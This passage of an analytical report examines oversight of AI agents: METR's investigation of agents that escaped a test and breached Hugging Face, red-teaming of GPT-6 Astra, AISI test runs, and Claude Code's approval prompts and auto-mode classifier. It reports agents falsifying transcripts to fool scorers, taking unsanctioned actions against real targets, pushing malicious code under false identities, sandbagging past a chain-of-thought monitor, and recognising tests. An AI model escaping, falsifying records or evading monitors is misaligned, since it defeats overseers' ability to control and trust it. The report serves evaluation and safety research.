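The second analyst was a poor check on the first because both ran on the same model. METR says it noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but it can't rule them out and isn't confident it would have noticed them. A different model might have given a more independent reading, although the investigators would still have needed time to settle the disagreements.

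Some of METR's findings are therefore more certain than others. The figure of 1,200 agents on the board rests largely on a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of each transcript. The account of the agents' motives is less certain still, because it relies on passages that the AI analysts selected and often summarised. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' mistakes, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without these analysts.

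### Altered transcripts

An agent with enough access to its environment can falsify the record that people later read. METR found deliberate alterations in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it evaluated. Those it found were all small tests and easy to recognise. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw little sign that they were trying to mislead human readers.

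The number is probably too low. The investigators' first search for deception missed these alterations, and the later one still missed a known alteration by the agent that had started the main board. METR also can't rule out more skilful alterations. It argues that these tests are far from a forgery that leaves no trace, and that it would have expected to find attempts of intermediate quality. The argument is reasonable, but METR relied on the same AI analysts to find such attempts.

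OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI had supplied the transcripts. OpenAI may mean that no agent went back and changed a log, and METR found no successful case of that either.

The catching formula assumes that a transcript shows what happened. If part of the transcript is false, a careful reader may not notice, and neither may an AI reading the same text. Reviewers then need a second record that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face's own logs served this purpose in July, when the company had none of the transcripts but could see the intrusion in its logs.

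### Limits that OpenAI set

OpenAI restricted the investigation to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its response. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the tests continue on 27 June and restarted them on 7 July, which is the most important gap in understanding why human review failed.

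The investigators depended on OpenAI to extract the data and could not run new experiments on the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

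METR also discloses that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied the data that showed its first selection had been incomplete.

### OpenAI's reply in October

On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an expanded monitoring system in which several layers of AI monitors pass suspicious cases to people. According to Diario TI, for some sensitive work the system also compares the transcript with network logs, which could help expose a falsified record.

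OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through this system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of the result. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack.

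It is also unclear which escape OpenAI means. According to its timeline, agents were on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour later would have given three days' warning. OpenAI is probably counting from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If so, it is unclear whether the monitors would have flagged the earlier access.

Better evidence comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. According to Business Today, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A response within 18 minutes would have been fast enough to interrupt the July attack at almost every stage, if the reviewer had decided to stop the run.

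According to OpenAI's August report, teams that receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. Responders who see only part of what is going on, as they did on 27 June, would then have to justify letting the run continue.

OpenAI monitors the training of its most advanced models and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, at intervals rather than continuously. It checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Diario TI (2026) reports that METR and Redwood tested an earlier version of the system and found that an agent could put off monitoring indefinitely. They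 also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI admits that outside the training of its most advanced models, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are off. In the August report, OpenAI promises to page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, so it is uncertain how the working-hours limit would apply to a test like ExploitGym. If it did apply, an alert that arrived just after 5 p.m. on a Friday would go unread for almost 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. In July, the agents took about 44 hours, over a weekend, to get from the first leaked data to a copy of Hugging Face's private source code.

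## Human red-teaming before a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than eight weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra is the first model OpenAI has classed as "Critical" in cyber capability, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report accompanying the model, describes how several outside organisations tried to make Astra misbehave or help with something dangerous before the release.

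### The testers of GPT-6 Astra

| Tester | Access | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four private red-teaming firms | Model with safeguards, and feedback on what blocked each attempt | Not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Apollo Research | Near-final version, with visible chain of thought for two days | Three days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
| AISI | Simulated cyber tests, among others | "Limited" | Malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs |
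| SecureBio | Versions with and without safeguards | Not given | Safeguarded version refused 82.9% of requests it should have refused |
| Irregular | Test environments without internet access | Not given | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges |

The four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals and filters. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked help that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model competent enough to provide that help. The firms combined human expertise with automated methods. They could see more than an ordinary user because the feedback showed which layer of safeguards had stopped them. They had also worked with OpenAI on earlier releases.

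OpenAI does not say how many people at these firms took part, how many hours they worked or how long before the release they stopped. It does say that one part of its own automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), counting only the model under attack. The human hours matter because the four firms found nothing, and that result gives more assurance if the testers tried hard.

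### What an empty result is worth

Two exercises with Astra show how much a negative result depends on the test. Irregular, the company that ran the test environments in Anthropic's July disclosures, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it without giving it any ideas, it produced a working attack on each. The targets and conditions differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who read only Irregular's result might have concluded that Astra couldn't break into hardened systems.

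Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, noting that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to the jailbreak tests, since an attacker with more time than the four firms had might succeed.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK institute, compares how long its experts took to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. They looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests. They needed ten minutes for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the later one, because they had to develop a new attack. That is about 40 times the effort, but they succeeded both times, as they had with every system AISI had tested.

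The increase is real progress, but it comes from two systems in one of the best-defended fields. AISI found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and that the same system could be much easier to break in other fields. More capable models were not reliably more robust. Experts could still break newer models after that report. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

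These times show why a fixed test period becomes less informative as safeguards improve. A five-hour test of AISI's later system would probably have found nothing, although a few more hours would have produced a universal jailbreak. If the next system takes 40 hours to break, a week-long test may also find nothing. A developer can judge how much effort an attack takes from a report that testers needed seven hours, but can do so from a report that they found nothing only if it states how long they tried.

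### Two thousand attackers

Public competitions bring in far more people than a developer can hire. In 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, and AISI ran a one-month contest with cash prizes. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would help judge it. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models, mainly by prompt injection (giving an agent text that overrides its instructions). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts across 44 realistic scenarios, of which more than 60,000, or about one in 30, succeeded. DevContentOps' *AI Agents Crumble Under Real-World Attacks* (2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000, which would average about 900 attempts each.

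Participants were paid to succeed and could repeat whatever worked, so the one-in-30 rate doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. The spread of successful attacks is more worrying. The organisers built a benchmark from the contest's attacks, and those attacks broke nearly 100% of the agents' policies. Like AISI, Zou and colleagues found little connection between a model's capability and its robustness.

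CAISI later analysed a different Gray Swan contest, in which participants hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a website. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 models. It doesn't give the total number of successful attacks, but at least one succeeded against each model. The paper behind this analysis, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, also examines whether attacks left the user unaware of the manipulation. An unaware user is likely to accept the harmful result as legitimate, so human approval offers little protection against such attacks.

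Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks on weaker models rarely worked on robust ones. A collection of old attacks can therefore make a new model look safe. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its contests of early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those contests took place months before Astra's release, so a person who could adapt to Astra's answers might well do better. The contest has since become a regular event, which gives developers fresher attacks; there were six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

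### From thousands of tests to a billion conversations

Even a well-designed test will miss behaviour that is rare enough. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. The chance of seeing it in 10,000 test conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, yet it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. If the behaviour never appeared in the 10,000 tests, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound allows up to about 300,000 cases in a billion conversations.

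Testers would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. At five minutes each, that is roughly 190 working years for one person. Automation helps a lot. Apollo found 17 cases in 10,000 runs of Astra, and a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding none. But even with automation, testers can't run a billion realistic trials before every release.

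Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk without observing the failure. It relies on the fact that a model answers the same query differently each time. A query that gets a refusal today may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer tomorrow, and that chance carries information even if every answer so far has been safe. The method has four steps:

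1. Testers collect, say, 1,000 queries of the kind they expect after release.
2. For each query, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the harmful behaviour. They can sample many answers or, for a specific answer, calculate the chance from the model's own word probabilities.
3. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and see how the probability rises towards the top of the ranking.
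4. They extend that trend to the number of queries expected after release.

The trend is a straight line if testers plot −log(−log p) against log n, where p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log p by the same proportion. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Another reduction of a third gives a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and a further one gives about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. Testers who had tried each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

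Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model may not act in real work as it answers such questions.

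A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but still more useful than a result of zero. The method's assumptions are the larger problem. It requires test queries to resemble later ones, but attackers change their queries when they fail. It also depends on ten data points and on a test large enough to show how extreme cases behave. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 10,000 tests to a billion conversations spans five. They expect the trend to continue that far, but had no data to confirm it.

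### AISI's 122 runs

Testers can also miss frequent behaviour if they are measuring something else. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to measure how capable they were. It deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber filters, a common practice in such tests. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

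Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

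The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the security alert, but had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions often enough that a person who read ten of its 43 transcripts at random would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one. But reading the transcripts after the test would have been too late to stop the agents from contacting people.

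AISI cautions that it saw only a few events and that the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits, though agents also went beyond their limits in runs without that mistake. AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI tested Astra in a simulation based on recent cases of this kind, with other AI models producing the results of every action. Astra acted maliciously against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A tester who had tried only 50 runs with the clearer instructions would have had about an 82% chance of seeing no malicious actions, so a small change in wording could have determined whether the tester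 saw the behavior at all.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is now common and can make any of these results misleading. The rates below are the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

| Setting | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Astra | 41.1% |
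| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated continuations of real coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated continuations of real coding work at OpenAI | Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra was often aware of being tested and the test was short. The lower rates of awareness in OpenAI's simulation suggest that tests built from real work are harder to recognise. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell the simulated runs from the originals, and the model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

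Testers could discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI did this in its simulation and still found about 57% fewer serious misalignment flags for Astra than for Sol. This result supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better, but only if a model that suspects a test writes down its suspicion. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra can also do more reasoning without writing anything. The measured rates are therefore best read as minimums.

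A model that suspects it is being tested can skew the results in either direction. It may behave well because it expects someone to read the transcript, in which case Apollo's count of 17 cases is too low. It may also attack more freely because it thinks the environment is simulated. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it, so the 60 attacks may overstate what it would do to real targets. AISI still does not dismiss the attacks, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly called real systems simulated.

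### Skills that the testers lack

Red-teamers also have to draw out a dangerous ability and recognise it when it appears. In biology, models now outscore many of the specialists who might test them. On a set of difficult questions about virology experiments reported by OpenAI, 36 experts averaged 22.1% and Astra scored 55.8%. On a test of errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% and Astra scored 48.4%. Experts did better on errors in published procedures, scoring 54% to Astra's 41.4%, although Astra's refusals lowered its score.

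Specialists write and check the answer key for tests like these in advance, but a red-teamer who makes up a question during a session has no key. Recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so the scores overstate how hard it is to judge answers. Even so, a tester who gets most such questions wrong will struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran into this problem with Astra. One response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria of a biosecurity test, but its expert reviewers still doubted the response's efficiency and reliability, and it remained uncertain whether the response would work in practice.

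OpenAI's newer biology tests compare the model's predictions with unpublished laboratory results, so the correct answers come from experiments. This works at the third level of the scale, where people can check work only with tools. People still have to decide what score would indicate danger. OpenAI says this is difficult, and it based several of its thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

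Hacking is easier to judge because an attack either works or fails. Even so, OpenAI's experts realised only after Astra's first successful attack on the browser that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections. They then had Astra adapt the attack to the released version, and the adapted attack worked.

A model could also hide a skill on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and an AI monitor that read the chain of thought recognised fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. Relying on a low red-team score therefore means partly trusting the model, though this test isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being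 told to.

### Automated testers and people

Developers increasingly use AI models as red-teamers. In Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and the surrounding systems, tries out situations on the model under test, and passes the transcript to another model for grading. AISI used its own version of Petri for the simulated attacks by Astra. Petri suits a broad search for problems, while Anthropic's Bloom measures how often one known behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to test for it.

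Automated testers are much better than people at measuring rates. A human team could hardly stage 999 long cyber tests to learn that a change of wording cut attacks from 60 to 2. OpenAI's simulation covered 54,218 coding tasks and produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference that someone reading a few hundred transcripts would not have noticed. OpenAI's automated and internal searches also found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then added safeguards against these jailbreaks. The searches had access to the chain of thought and internal safeguard policies, which probably explains part of their advantage over the four outside firms.

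People are still better at finding attacks that the model hasn't been prepared for. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and in tests Astra resisted GPT-Red's hidden instructions 99.79% of the time. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The figure for Gray Swan's attacks, which came from a public competition, was 8.5%. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training against a machine protects less well against people. OpenAI partly addresses this by testing for jailbreaks with automated attackers that it kept out of training.

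An automated search also depends on its designers' idea of where to look. Jones and colleagues point out that it can miss a behaviour by exploring the wrong kind of input, and can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use. The simulation that AISI ran on Astra was created because models had already attacked real open-source projects. In AISI's July incident, the maintainer who refused the malicious code had no scenario or grading instructions and judged that the contribution was wrong.

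### How long the testers get

AISI has warned that faster releases may leave too little time to check for cheating. The Astra card describes short outside tests. Apollo had three days and could see the chain of thought for two of them. AISI says that limited time made its analysis of how well people could monitor Astra less thorough, and it did not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

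In Apollo's three days of testing, one experiment comprised 30,000 runs of the model. Ten people reading for six hours a day over those three days would have had about 22 seconds per run, with no time left for Apollo's other five test environments. More computing power doesn't give people more time to read, and the model's visible reasoning, which a person would most want to read, was available for less than the three days.

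Some abilities also take longer than a few days to reveal. Astra needed 29 hours for its first attack on the browser and 12 more for the official version, so a three-day test would have had time for only one such attempt unless several ran in parallel. In earlier work, AISI's staff raised a model's score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points after spending two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave it, so a tester with three days would have reported a lower score.

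OpenAI describes its jailbreak testing as rigorous. It points out that firms it has worked with across several launches already know its policies and safeguards, and that testing continues after release. It is fair to expect more from a short test by one of these firms than from a test of the same length by a newcomer. But fixes made after release come too late for anyone already harmed, and they cannot make up for the work AISI had not finished when OpenAI decided to release the model.

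The card does not show whether test periods have become shorter, because it gives no comparable dates for earlier models. Developers could settle the question by publishing how many days of access each outside tester had, how many hours people worked, and any changes made to the model afterwards.

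## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

After a release, much of the review falls to the people who use the model. A coding agent runs commands on its user's computer, and a mistaken command can delete files or publish a password before anyone reads the finished code. Many coding agents therefore ask the user to sign off on an action before they run it. A permission prompt shows the proposed action, and the agent waits for the user to allow or refuse it.

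The most detailed figures on how people answer approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to its documentation page *Permission modes*, the agent in Manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance, or start a session in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

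Approval prompts concern decisions that users otherwise mostly leave to the agent. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which command to run. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

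### From 93% to 97%

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves actions instead of the user. One reason, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was that users accepted 93% of permission prompts anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August, so the share of prompts users refused had more than halved.

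Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve actions by reflex. That may be right, but newer models may also propose fewer actions that deserve a refusal. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

Many users had also stopped seeing most of the prompts, so the 97% describes only those that still appeared. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses prompts. About half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through.

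### Two users with the same approval rate

Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, five of them for harmful actions. A user who refuses 30 prompts at random stops 0.15 harmful actions on average, a detection rate of 3%. An attentive user who refuses all five harmful actions and 25 others has the same 97% approval rate but a detection rate of 100%.

A reviewer that approves more actions can also stop more harmful ones. In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would stop about four of the five harmful actions and about four of the 995 harmless ones. It would approve 99.2% of all actions, more than either user, but stop almost 28 times as many harmful ones as the user who refuses at random.

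A planted dangerous command would quickly distinguish the two users, because the attentive one would refuse it and the careless one would approve it 97% of the time. Real users fall somewhere in between, so measuring their detection rate takes more than one planted command. An organisation could also examine the commands that each user refused. One in six of the attentive user's refusals stopped something harmful, compared with one in 200 of the careless user's. This check involves reading only 30 commands per user, but it doesn't find the harmful commands that the user approved. To have a 95% chance of finding one of those, someone would need to examine about 600 of the careless user's approved commands.

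It would also help to know how long users take to answer, and how often they approve deletions compared with routine commands. Anthropic instead reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users are evidently willing to refuse, but they can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how well they recognise danger.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

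Anthropic has tested whether people catch dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for permission. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is barely better than the user who refuses 3% at random. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), however long the session. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

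The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people at work. The dangerous command was also rare, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved each action refused 142 of the 238 actions (60%) that went beyond the agent's task. Each of them saw seven such actions, so overreach was not rare, and the actions differed from Anthropic's planted commands. The 13.6% is therefore not a fixed limit on what people can detect. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, those who instead wrote their own permission policies in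 advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 10 to 40 points).

### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a command from its text. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompts gave too little information. Incident reports don't include cases in which a prompt prevented harm, so they can't show how often prompts work.

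*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that is harmless in one folder and destructive in another. A user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". A separate file in the folder determines what this command deletes. In one case it removes only files that the computer can generate again, and in the other it removes the source code and its history, but the approval prompt would look the same in both.

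The user has to open the file to tell them apart. If that takes 30 seconds and the user sees 200 prompts in a day, checking them all takes 100 minutes. The command looks like work at the first level of the scale, which the reviewer could have done, but the reviewer may need a tool that shows the command's effects to judge it safely.

Wu and colleagues built such a tool, called Caper. It runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changed, and gives a short report to an AI approver. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that used the same commands. With the report, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. It also blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 61.8% without the report.

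The same report might also help people, although the experiment tested only AI approvers. Caper can't take back data that has already left the isolated environment, so it has to cut off the network while the command runs. Malicious software could also detect the environment and delay its harm, and neither of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used included an attacker who tried this.

### From approving to watching

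Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

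Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when necessary. It advises against rules that require approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the planted-command study supports its doubts about step-by-step approval.

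The evidence that users are watching for danger is weaker. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that new users approved each action partly because that was the default at the time. The fall in interventions by its staff could mean that the agent needed less correction, that people paid less attention, or both.

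Watching the agent also loses the main advantage of approving each action beforehand, since the user may see a deletion only after it has happened. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. That is longer than the half hour after which Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals.

### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, the agent can read files, search them, and edit those inside the project folder without review. A classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't sway it towards approval. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way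 to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

The careful second check reduced the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted that increase in exchange for fewer interruptions.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
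|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what staff had asked for | 17% | Not applicable |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not given |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% | Not given |
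| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

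The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks that left the target or the permitted scope unclear. The researchers don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were so different from ordinary use. But they also found that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them later through version control, so the check is left to whoever reviews the finished code.

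### Automatic approval as the default

Auto mode started as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans. Users who had set a different default could keep it. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

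The planted-command study is the best evidence for the change. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

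In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Little of this is due to the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is safer than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison doubts that the classifier could stop a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to run it as a normal step before testing. A person reading the prompt might well approve that step too. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

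For a user who approved almost everything by reflex, the prompt was a review in name only, and replacing it probably reduces the risk. A careful user loses some protection. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the change "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The new default also makes many users depend on the same classifier. An attacker who finds a command that the classifier reliably approves could use it against all of them, whereas some careful users might have refused it.

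In auto mode, users can still require human approval by writing rules that force a prompt for chosen actions. Prompting only for the most dangerous actions would make prompts much less frequent. In Anthropic's autonomy study, an AI model classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. If that rate held in Claude Code, a user prompted only for irreversible actions would see about eight prompts per 1,000 actions and could spend several minutes on each. Selecting these actions is difficult, because a rule that matches the text of a command would treat both versions of "make clean && make" alike.

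## Reviewing code that AI wrote

Auto mode relies on code review as the later check on edits to project files. Many teams require it before a change goes into their product.

### The gate before a merge

A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove and usually explains the reason. Automated tests run on the change. A second person reads it, asks questions or requests corrections, and approves it once satisfied. The change is merged into the main version of the code only after that approval. Code review is therefore a sign-off gate, and the approver normally reads the work itself instead of a summary.

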